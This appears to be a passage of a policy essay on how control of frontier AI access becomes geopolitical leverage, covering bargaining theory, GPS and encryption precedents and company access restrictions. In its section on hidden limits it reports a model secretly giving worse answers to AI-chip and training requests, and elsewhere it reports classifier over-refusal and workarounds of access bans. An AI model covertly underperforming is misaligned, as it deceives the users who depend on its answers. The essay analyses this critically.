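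Distillation can transfer only part of a model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 per cent. To acquire skills that take many steps, a model usually also has to learn from its own attempts, which takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one. The evidence for this is thin, because most of it comes from a few benchmarks.

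Developers forbid distillation in their terms of service and close the accounts of customers they catch. They can also limit the number of requests, or hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which is often more useful for training than the final answer. But a determined competitor can open new accounts under other names. The surest defence is to sell the best model only to trusted customers or to nobody, but the developer then gives up revenue. All these measures restrict access, so a company protecting its lead already has a commercial reason to build tools to shut users out.

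### Automated AI research

AI systems could widen the gap between the leading developer and its competitors by doing AI research. The developer with the best model would use it to build a better one faster than competitors could, then use that model to build the next. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, both are moving at the same pace, and AI then doubles only the leader's pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the distance between them has grown from six months' worth of progress to eighteen. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's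 present level. In this example the forward-looking gap is eighteen months, but the backward-looking gap, which is the usual measure and the one used for all the lags in the table above, is only nine.

If AI doubled both companies' pace, the lag would shrink to three months, since the follower would make the same progress in half the time. Followers can use AI in their research too, including models they rent from the leader. The gap grows only if the leader gets more out of AI than followers do, because it either keeps its best model to itself or has the compute to run many more copies.

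In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research were noticeable at most. It expected these gains to grow much larger within a few years, which could widen the companies' lead in capability even if their lead in compute stayed the same. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by about the same amount each year since the first reasoning models appeared, whereas a feedback loop in AI research should make it rise faster each year.

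If automated research had already given the American companies a runaway lead, open-weight models should have fallen further behind during 2026. Their lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in October gives little sign of that. But this estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, and gains from automated research that speed up further research would appear first in models that a company keeps for its own researchers.

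### A lead of months and a lead that lasts

How much a six-month gap between closed and open models matters depends on what a country needs the model for. In cyber defence it can be decisive. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A country that has to wait for the open model loses that time.

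By the time others catch up with the leading models, the leaders have released something better. An excluded country would therefore stay about six months behind, and the loss to its economy would continue from year to year. If competitors could instead close the gap permanently in six months, a controller would have little power over the economy as a whole, because a government could refuse the demand, use a weaker model for a while and then be no worse off than anyone else.

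The size of that loss depends on how fast models improve. If the useful work a frontier model can do doubles every year, a fallback six months behind does 29 per cent less. A country where AI accounts for 10 per cent of output then loses about 3.4 per cent of its output under the Cobb-Douglas formula. With a lag of eighteen months, the fallback does 65 per cent less and the loss is about 10 per cent.

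Open-weight models could fall eighteen months behind the strongest models even without automated research. Nearly all the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. Epoch AI observed in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, and that Meta, once the main American champion of open models, had wavered. If every developer stopped releasing open models, those already in circulation would still work, but after a year they would be eighteen months behind.

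The argument therefore depends on the controller continually renewing its lead, but the lead doesn't have to grow. Only the more extreme claim that one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on a widening lead, and the evidence for that is still weak. American companies as a group have kept renewing their lead over open-weight models since at least 2023. No single company has kept such a lead over its American competitors, so a lasting threat to withhold the best AI would require either an agreement among those companies or an order from their government.

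## When the power to refuse access becomes leverage

If the US government ordered every American developer to stop serving a country, that country would lose some output every year, but its leaders might still refuse to change any laws to regain access. Cuba has kept its political system despite a US trade embargo in place since 1962. Refusing access can therefore do great harm without winning any concessions, so the argument's fourth premise, that the threat of refusal brings concessions, needs its own conditions.

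### Power as the other side's dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain power over its smaller neighbours. Both sides benefited from the trade, but the neighbours needed it more, so Germany could use the possibility of cutting it off to get its way. Hirschman thought ordinary trade between a large country and a small one could create the same power even if nobody planned it.

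Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, bases a general theory of power on dependence. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and sets it equal to B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants something that A controls, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. For a country that uses AI, how much it wants access is AI's importance to its economy, and how easily it can find an alternative depends on the frontier premium.

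On this view, power is a property of the relationship between two parties. A developer may have a lot of power over a small country whose hospitals run on its model, and none over a bank that can switch models in an afternoon. Customers usually have some power over the developer too, and the developer's advantage is the difference between the two. The developer's power is hard to observe because it exists before the developer has demanded anything.

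*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) measures leverage by the largest concession a threat can extract. A target meets a demand only if doing so leaves it at least as well off as resisting would. If a controller asks for more than this maximum, the target resists and the controller gets nothing.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman studied pairs of trading partners, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study networks with a few heavily used hubs. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s to replace slow and insecure telegrams. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Each new member made the service more useful to the others and harder to leave.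 The banks wanted efficiency, but they also gave the governments with authority over SWIFT a means of coercion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways to exploit a hub. The chokepoint effect is a state's capacity to limit or penalise others' use of the hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate, is the capacity to collect the information that passes through. For either, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and suitable laws and agencies at home. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could use both effects as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect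 information but had no institutions for ordering companies to cut off other countries.

When customers reach a model through an API, the provider can block their accounts (the chokepoint effect) and read every request they send (the panopticon effect). If a foreign ministry uses the model to draft its position for a trade negotiation, the provider's government may have legal powers to obtain the draft. Contracts that forbid the provider from storing requests reduce this risk but do not remove it. Usage records could also show where refusing access would do the most harm, for example which hospitals or tax offices send the most work. The two effects conflict in one way, because a country that loses access stops sending requests that the provider could read.

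A model provider has a weaker hold on its customers than SWIFT has. An insurer can move its claims processing to another model on its own, but a bank cannot switch messaging services alone because it needs to reach other banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that their theory applies to goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Customers can choose from three to five frontier developers, so no single company is a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. The US government comes much closer to being one because it has authority over all of these developers.

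### Four conditions for leverage

The power to refuse access becomes leverage when four conditions hold:

1. The other side would lose a lot, because it relies on AI for important work and has no good substitute.
2. The controller would lose little. Otherwise the other side will expect it to back down.
3. The controller can refuse selectively. If it has to shut out everyone, it loses all its customers and harms its friends.
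4. The threat is credible and ends if the other side meets the demand. The target must believe that resistance will bring refusal and that a concession will prevent it.

The Suez crisis of 1956 met all four. Britain had sent troops to Egypt to seize the canal, and currency traders were speculating against the pound. The United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's foreign exchange reserves. As Clayton and colleagues recount, the risk of a currency crisis led Britain to withdraw. The United States gave up little by withholding support, the threat targeted one country, and Britain could end the pressure by bringing its troops home.

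Cutting off only some users is a practical problem for AI companies. When the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. A provider that checks its customers' nationality in advance would not have this problem.

The second half of the fourth condition is easy to overlook. A company can promise to keep serving a country that drops a tax bill, but its own government may not let it. A government can also make a promise that its successor breaks. Such doubts reduce what the target will give up.

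### How much a country should concede

An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Country B produces 1,000 a year, and AI accounts for 40 per cent of that output. B's best substitute for provider A's models does 30 per cent less useful work. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, losing access to A's models would reduce B's output by 133 a year, while A would lose 10 a year in sales. A threatens to refuse access unless B meets a demand, and B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A will carry out the threat if B resists. B's expected loss from resisting is about 66 a year, so B should concede up to that amount and reject any demand that would cost it more.

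If an open-weight model then narrows the gap to 5 per cent, B would lose only about 20 from a refusal, and the most it would concede would fall to about 10.

Both sums assume that B keeps access if it makes a concession. More generally, the largest concession worth making for B is (p − q) × L, where L is B's loss from being refused access, p is the chance of refusal if B resists, and q is the chance that B loses access even if it concedes.

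| Situation | Loss from refusal | Chance of refusal if B resists | Chance of refusal if B concedes | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 133 | 50% | 0% | 66 |
| B doubts A's promise | 133 | 50% | 30% | 27 |
| Another provider takes B on after three months | 33 | 50% | 0% | 17 |
| An open-weight model is only 5% behind | 20 | 50% | 0% | 10 |

If q is as high as p, B has no reason to concede anything, however much it depends on the model. The table also gives a rough value for independence. If B expected A to demand the maximum every year, keeping the better fallback available would be worth up to 56 a year to B.

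The assumption most likely to fail is that B has only one possible supplier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that AI developers will compete fiercely because they will struggle to lock in customers. If another American company offers B an equally good model, A can threaten B with no more than the cost of switching.

The example also treats B as a single decision-maker who weighs average gains and losses. Real governments may fear a month of unpaid pensions far more than a modest fall in annual output, and so would pay more than 66 to avoid the risk. They may also pay less, because voters could punish them for giving in to a foreign company. And A may make another demand next year, having learned that B pays.

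The 50 per cent figure also depends on what A stands to gain from cutting B off after B has said no. Doing so costs A 10 in sales and brings in nothing by itself. A has a reason to go ahead only if other customers are watching and will be more likely to give way in future. Those customers could also decide to find another supplier.

Even a small alternative supplier can do a lot to protect a country. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) find that power rises disproportionately as a controller approaches complete control. A country has almost no alternative when the controller has 95 per cent of the supply, but has meaningful options at 85 per cent. They give the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014. This weakened the financial sanctions that followed its full-scale invasion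 of Ukraine in 2022.

This result applies only partly to AI. A supplier with a tenth of the world's compute might be able to serve one medium-sized excluded country, but it could not serve every country outside the United States at once. It would also need a model good enough to replace the one its customers had lost.

### Why a controller might prefer money

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, makes a more basic objection to Hirschman's view. Unequal dependence does not by itself give the less dependent side political influence, because that side could use its bargaining power to get a better price instead. It will ask for a political concession only if trading economic benefits for it leaves both sides better off than a bargain over money alone.

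Suppose dropping a tax on foreign technology companies would cost B 50 and save A 30. Both do better if A keeps paying the tax and raises its fees by 40 than if A makes B drop it, since B then loses 40 instead of 50 and A gains 40 instead of 30. But if A fears that twenty other countries will copy the tax and cost it 200 in all, B would not accept fees high enough to make up for that, and A will want the law changed. Political demands are therefore most likely where a policy matters more to the controller than to the country that gives it up.

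A supplier that already charges the most its customers will pay has no leverage left over them, because they would lose little by leaving. Wagner applies the same reasoning to states and concludes that a large country that sets its tariffs to gain as much as possible from its trade cannot also use that trade for influence.

For frontier AI, this makes governments a more likely source of political demands than companies. Competition among developers keeps prices well below what the models are worth to many customers, so those customers would lose a lot if they were cut off. A government that can order all the developers to refuse them access could use that threat to extract political concessions. Since it doesn't collect the developers' fees, it has less reason than they do to accept a higher price instead.

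A government can also combine a threat to withhold AI with threats over other things a country needs. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. A threat to withhold a model might achieve little on its own but be enough to change the other country's decision when combined with threats over trade, finance or military intelligence.

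### The cost of refusing when compute is scarce

In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that a frontier AI provider loses less by refusing a customer than an ordinary software company does. Every request to a frontier model uses scarce chips, so a provider that refuses one customer can use the same chips to serve another. A software company can supply one more customer for almost nothing, so it loses nearly the whole price when it turns one away. European officials and technology veterans often infer that no American supplier would give up a large market, but willingness to pay is a much weaker assurance of access to frontier AI than it was with software.

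Suppose B pays A 10 a year for compute that costs 2 to run. If A's chips are fully occupied and the next customer waiting would pay 9, refusing B costs A only 1. If A has idle chips, it loses 10 in revenue by refusing B but saves 2 in running costs, for a net loss of 8. So Leicht's point holds fully only while compute is scarce.

Compute was scarce in the spring of 2026. According to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, Anthropic began charging business customers for each token they used in April, on top of a $20 fee per user, and attributed the change to a worsening shortage. But the shortage was uneven. Leicht reports that Anthropic was looking to rent less busy data centers, including one owned by its competitor xAI.

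Demand also varies over the day. BCG suggests that the price of using a model could rise and fall with supply and demand, as wholesale electricity prices do. A provider whose chips are fully used during the American working day may have spare capacity at night, when offices in Asia are open. Cutting off Asian customers would then free little compute at the hours when American customers want it. However, the provider could use the idle chips to train its next model, so refusing customers would still cost it less than it would cost a software company.

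Spare capacity weakens the threat in another way, because A's competitors would also have room for B. When every provider is full, B may be unable to find a replacement, even if no government has forbidden one.

In the worked example, A would lose only 10 while B would lose 133, so compute supply hardly affects how believable a threat against a small country is. But a threat against a large bloc that brings in, say, a quarter of the provider's revenue could be believable during a compute shortage and look like a bluff during a glut.

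Scarcity also gives a provider or a government a reason to refuse access that is unrelated to winning concessions. According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, when Anthropic wanted to give more customers its Mythos model, the US government objected, citing limited compute as well as security. A country turned away for lack of chips can offer to pay more, but changing its laws would not help it get access.

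### Refusals, threats, offers and uncertainty

People often describe any dependence on foreign AI as a form of coercion. But the four situations below give a country different choices.

| Situation | What the controller does | What the other side can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Denies access and asks for nothing | Find a substitute | A provider with no free chips turns a customer away |
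| Threat | Says it will end access unless the other side meets a demand | Concede or resist | US pressure on Britain over Suez |
| Conditional grant | Offers new access in return for something | Accept, or stay as it is | US offer of civilian nuclear technology to India in return for joining efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons |
| Uncertainty | Makes no demand but could end access later | Build alternatives or avoid giving offence | European reliance on US satellite navigation |

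Unlike a threat, which makes resisting worse, an offer makes complying better. Clayton and colleagues show that firms that expect threats start producing the threatened goods at home, whereas the promise of a benefit changes their plans much less.

The same terms can be an offer to one country and a threat to another. Suppose a provider says it will serve only countries that exempt it from a tax. A country that has never used the model can decline and carry on as before, but one that has built its tax office around the model faces a large loss if it declines. An offer can therefore become a threat once a country has accepted it and come to depend on the model.

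A country that turns down a conditional grant keeps what it has but may still fall behind if competitors accept. Leicht points out that AI can disrupt a country without being used there, because foreign firms may use it to produce the country's exports more cheaply and foreign criminals may use it to attack the country's computers.

Uncertainty about access can change what a government does even when no one has made a demand. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that unpredictable American technology policy gives allies a reason to spread their digital infrastructure across several countries. A cautious minister might also drop a bill that could annoy Washington, even though nobody there has mentioned it, and this concession would leave no trace.

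Successful threats are similarly hard to find, because a controller never has to carry them out. Clayton and colleagues try to get around this by using language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure. They find, for example, that Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls by doing more of their own research. The method works less well for governments because they do not hold earnings calls.

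### GPS and encryption

Before AI, two American technologies had already made other countries dependent on the United States. One was the Global Positioning System (GPS), a group of satellites whose signals let a receiver work out where it is. The US military runs GPS and gives civilians a free signal. Throughout the 1990s it deliberately made that signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. The European Union still went ahead with its own system, Galileo, which it approved in 2002 and which began service in 2016. China completed worldwide coverage with its BeiDou system in 2020.

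Withholding GPS would have met the first two conditions for leverage, because users abroad would have lost a lot and the United States would have lost no sales. It would have met the third poorly, because a satellite broadcasts to every receiver below it. The military can degrade or jam the signal over a region, but it cannot shut out one country's citizens while serving foreigners on the same street. The United States also did not publicly demand a concession in return for continued service. Even without a threat, uncertainty about access was enough to make Europe and China spend billions on their own systems. Most new phones can now use several systems, so losing GPS would do much less harm.

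Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant country can benefit from binding itself to use coercion sparingly, because others then have less reason to build alternatives. Clinton's decision was a weak commitment of this kind, since a later president could have reversed it. The US government made a stronger one in 2007, when it announced that future satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal in the old way, but by then Europe was already developing Galileo.

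The encryption controls of the 1990s failed for different reasons. US law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export only versions with short, 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that a researcher in France found one in about eight days in 1995 by trying them on ordinary computers. At the end of 1996, the government offered to let companies export stronger products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover the keys.

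Foreign buyers had little reason to want software that American officials could unlock, and they could get strong encryption elsewhere. The mathematical methods were public, and by 1999 companies outside the United States sold hundreds of encryption products. The controls therefore did little harm to foreigners, while American software companies lost sales and lobbied against the controls. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

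An open-weight model is like encryption software because anyone with a copy can run it, while a model behind an API is like GPS because the owner has to keep providing it. But an AI provider can also refuse a single account, which is not possible with a satellite signal, so a hosted frontier model is a better tool for coercion than either earlier technology was. It is also harder to replace permanently. Europe's Galileo navigation system took fourteen years to enter service, but a navigation system remains useful for decades. A country can have a substitute for a frontier model within months, but it will need a better one the following year.

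## How AI companies choose who may use their models

A company that hosts its own model can usually restrict a user's access without cutting it off entirely. The argument's third premise, that controllers can refuse access selectively, depends on how precisely companies can target these partial restrictions. AI companies have already tried at least eight kinds, often for a mix of public safety and commercial advantage.

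### The instruments

| Instrument | Whom it can single out | How fast it works | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model internal | Everyone outside the company | At once | Wait for a competitor's model, or steal the weights |
| Releasing it first to partners | Any organisation the developer passes over | At once for those left out | Hire a partner to do the work |
| Identity and ownership checks | A person or a company | Days or weeks per applicant | Borrow an approved account or hide the real owner |
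| Regional blocks | A country | Within hours | Relay requests through another country |
| Capability tiers | Subjects, and users without approval | With each request | Disguise the purpose of a request |
| Usage limits and price | Heavy users and poor ones | At once, unless a contract fixes the terms | Open several accounts, or use a cheaper model for easy work |
| Contract terms against building rivals | Competitors | Only after the developer detects a breach | Conceal what the answers are for |
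| Degraded answers | Subjects or accounts | With each request | Compare the answers with another model's, if they suspect anything |

Anthropic combined several ways of controlling access in June 2026, when it launched one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for approved partners, have the same weights. But Fable has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in the app, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. API customers get a refusal and a reason, unless they have arranged for the older model to answer.

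At the launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions set off a classifier. Some kinds of work set them off much more often, so the restriction can regularly obstruct a few customers even if most never notice it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the two models, reports that classifiers were set off in 20.9 per cent of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks. Fable scored 84.3 per cent on that test and Mythos 88 per cent.

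A developer can keep using capabilities that it withholds from its customers. Anthropic sent most of Fable's biology and chemistry requests to an older model, because the new one might help someone design a dangerous virus. Its own scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to design proteins for possible drugs. The company reported that parts of this work went about ten times faster, and that nine of 14 targets yielded strong candidates, which it was investigating further. It planned to give a small number of outside biologists access later. The danger may well justify the restriction, but Anthropic could still do research with the model that its customers could not.

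Price is a cruder way to choose users because anyone who can pay gets access. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable cost $10 and $50. A developer can make price selective by giving free credits to the customers it prefers.

Most of these methods require the developer to monitor its customers. With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. It promised to use the records only for safety, to log all employee access to them, and to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases. A business that had insisted that its data not be stored had to accept this or use a weaker model.

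### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners that would use it to repair their own systems: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

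Organisations outside the programme spent the next two months lobbying to get in, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose partners because a successful attack on each one's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic would not name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

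Anthropic defends the staged release by saying it gives partners time to repair flaws before attackers get similar models. In June it expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards.

The early results support this defence for companies that maintain their own code. Anthropic reported in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, did worse. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90 days for repairs remained and that it had probably missed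 some patches, but some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Anthropic's published repair data, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

Critics reply that the chosen partners also gain a head start over their competitors. ABI Research, a technology research firm, accepts that starting with the vendors whose failure would do the most damage is practical, but argues that this entrenches their market power. Leicht describes cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments reading the April announcement and finding only a limited set of American corporations named as partners.

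A partner's head start matters more for some uses of the model than for others. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who uses Windows is safer, including Microsoft's competitors. But if CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks use the model to improve the security services they sell, a start-up without access may lose customers to them. Security is a strong reason to let companies repair widely used code, but a much weaker reason to let them improve the products they sell.

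The published list of partners does not show whether Anthropic chose them for security or for business reasons, because any company whose failure would harm 100 million people is almost certain to be large, and large companies are also the most valuable customers. Two facts favour the security explanation. Google was among the first partners although its models compete with Anthropic's, and the programme included maintainers of free software, who bring in little revenue. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* stressed that these maintainers would get the tools for free. The applications Anthropic turned down would be better evidence. If it refused small vendors whose code was as widely used as a large partner's, and could not show that their security was weaker, commercial value would be the more likely reason.

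OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards when, on 7 May, it offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access by how each handles a request for a working attack on a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model refuses. The version for verified security workers writes the attack and tests it on a practice server, but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber is only slightly more capable, but it will run the attack against a live system for users with permission to test that system.

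OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide" who gets to defend themselves, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. OpenAI had admitted thousands of people and organisations to its programme but still decided who reached the highest level. In October Anthropic adopted a similar system, in which security teams can apply for three tiers of access.

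The comparison also shows that one company's refusal may not keep a user out for long. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). A defender of critical infrastructure that Anthropic had passed over in April could therefore apply to OpenAI for a comparable model a month later.

### Companies under Chinese ownership

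Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies used its models through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred these subsidiaries too. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* excludes any organisation controlled by companies from a barred region, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation that such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50 per cent of. For example, a software firm in Singapore loses access if a company in Beijing owns 60 per cent of its shares, but if the company owns 40 per cent, the firm keeps access unless the company controls it in some other way.

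Anthropic gave both a security reason and a commercial one in its announcement. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, even through their foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic also objected that such companies could distil its models and compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries, including Anthropic itself.

The breadth of the rule suggests that competition was not the only motive. A company that wanted only to hold back competitors could have refused Chinese AI developers and still sold to Chinese-owned carmakers and game studios. Anthropic refused them all, which could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The rule also covers owners from the other regions Anthropic does not serve, most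 of which have no AI developers that threaten its business. But a ban this broad excludes many companies that pose no obvious military risk. If a subsidiary could prove that its parent had no access to its data and no way to use the model for distillation, it would be hard to justify refusing it for the reasons Anthropic gave.

Ownership checks are clearly defined but difficult to enforce. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes "transfer stations", services that pass requests from China through accounts abroad. This reportedly breaks Anthropic's terms but neither country's law. Anthropic looks for signs of it, such as the time zone set on a user's computer, and closes the accounts it catches. Anthropic also described itself as the only frontier company that refuses to serve Chinese-controlled subsidiaries outside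 China. If so, a subsidiary in Singapore that loses access to Claude can still buy a frontier model from another American developer.

### The coding company Windsurf

Windsurf made a program that helps software engineers write code, and many of its customers used it with Claude. In spring 2025 news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying the company for $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its models, with less than five days' notice according to Windsurf's chief executive. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed the sale and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

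Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news of OpenAI's $3 billion takeover of the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of compute, but Anthropic gave no security reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

The compute shortage can explain why Anthropic had to limit somebody, but not why it chose Windsurf. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that three competing coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models from the first day. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude through their own Anthropic accounts, and a request takes about as much compute whichever account it comes from. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, launched a few months before,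 competed with all four products, so only the expected sale to OpenAI set Windsurf apart.

Later events support the same conclusion. Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through in July 2025, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the company instead. Windsurf soon regained full access to Claude.

Anthropic demanded nothing from Windsurf, so its refusal was not a threat, but it may still influence other companies. A start-up that builds its product on Claude now knows that it could lose the model as soon as news of a sale to OpenAI gets out, before it has received any money. This makes the sale riskier for the start-up and reduces the start-up's value to OpenAI. A provider can therefore discourage other customers from a choice it dislikes by refusing one customer, without stating a condition.

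### Hidden limits on AI developers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card described a restriction that users would not be able to see. If someone asked for help developing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or building training software, Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways to do this: rewriting the request before the model processed it, shifting the model's internal activity as it worked, or adjusting a small set of its weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic has since replaced the system card's wording, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original.

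An AI company cannot win a concession by secretly making its model's answers worse, because the target does not know there is anything to bargain over. But this can hold a competitor back more effectively than an open refusal. A laboratory that is refused will switch to another model the same day, while one that gets slightly bad advice may follow it for weeks and blame its own engineers for the poor results.

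AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, protested within hours against its covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as a pretext for monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not lift them. It now openly sends requests flagged by its classifiers to Opus 4.8, or refuses them through the API and gives a reason.

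Anthropic gave three reasons for the limits. In the system card, it said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company's terms forbid customers from building competing models, and that foreign adversaries must not use Claude to improve their chips. The ban on competing models is a commercial rule, which the company called standard in the industry. The concern about adversaries explains only part of the policy, because the classifiers respond to the subject of a request, so they would also stop a chip designer in California.

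The worry about other developers' safeguards is harder to separate from self-interest. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company that really wanted to slow AI down would stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic did the opposite. But a company that sincerely believes it is more careful than its competitors would also want to slow them down while continuing its own work, so both motives lead to the same policy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that both may have played a part and that each is legitimate. The motives would lead to different decisions if a competitor with safeguards as good as Anthropic's asked for an exemption. A company concerned only with safety could grant it, while one protecting its lead would refuse.

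The computer scientist Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic's motive matters less than its assumption that the decision was its own to make. Anthropic reversed the decision in about a day, which suggests that public criticism can restrain a company. But the critics knew about the practice only because Anthropic had disclosed it, in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Otherwise, customers would have had to infer from a few poor answers that someone was deliberately weakening the model, even though every model sometimes gives poor answers.

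## Export controls on chips, model weights and remote use

A government can restrict access to AI at four layers of the industry, whereas a company can refuse only what it sells. Suppose a hospital group in Jakarta wants an AI model to read its scans. It can buy chips and run a model on them, rent chips in someone else's data center, obtain a closed model's weights from the developer under contract, or send its scans to a developer's API. The United States has some means of restricting each of these options.

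US export controls on chips apply well beyond the United States. They cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, which practically every maker of high-end chips uses. A shipment from Taiwan to Indonesia can therefore need the US government's permission. With model weights and remote use, there may be no shipment to stop, so the government's reach depends on what the law counts as an export.

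### What US law counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which of these need a licence, and for which destinations and purposes. An export is a transfer of such an item out of the United States, which includes shipping a server, emailing source code abroad or putting a program where people abroad can download it.

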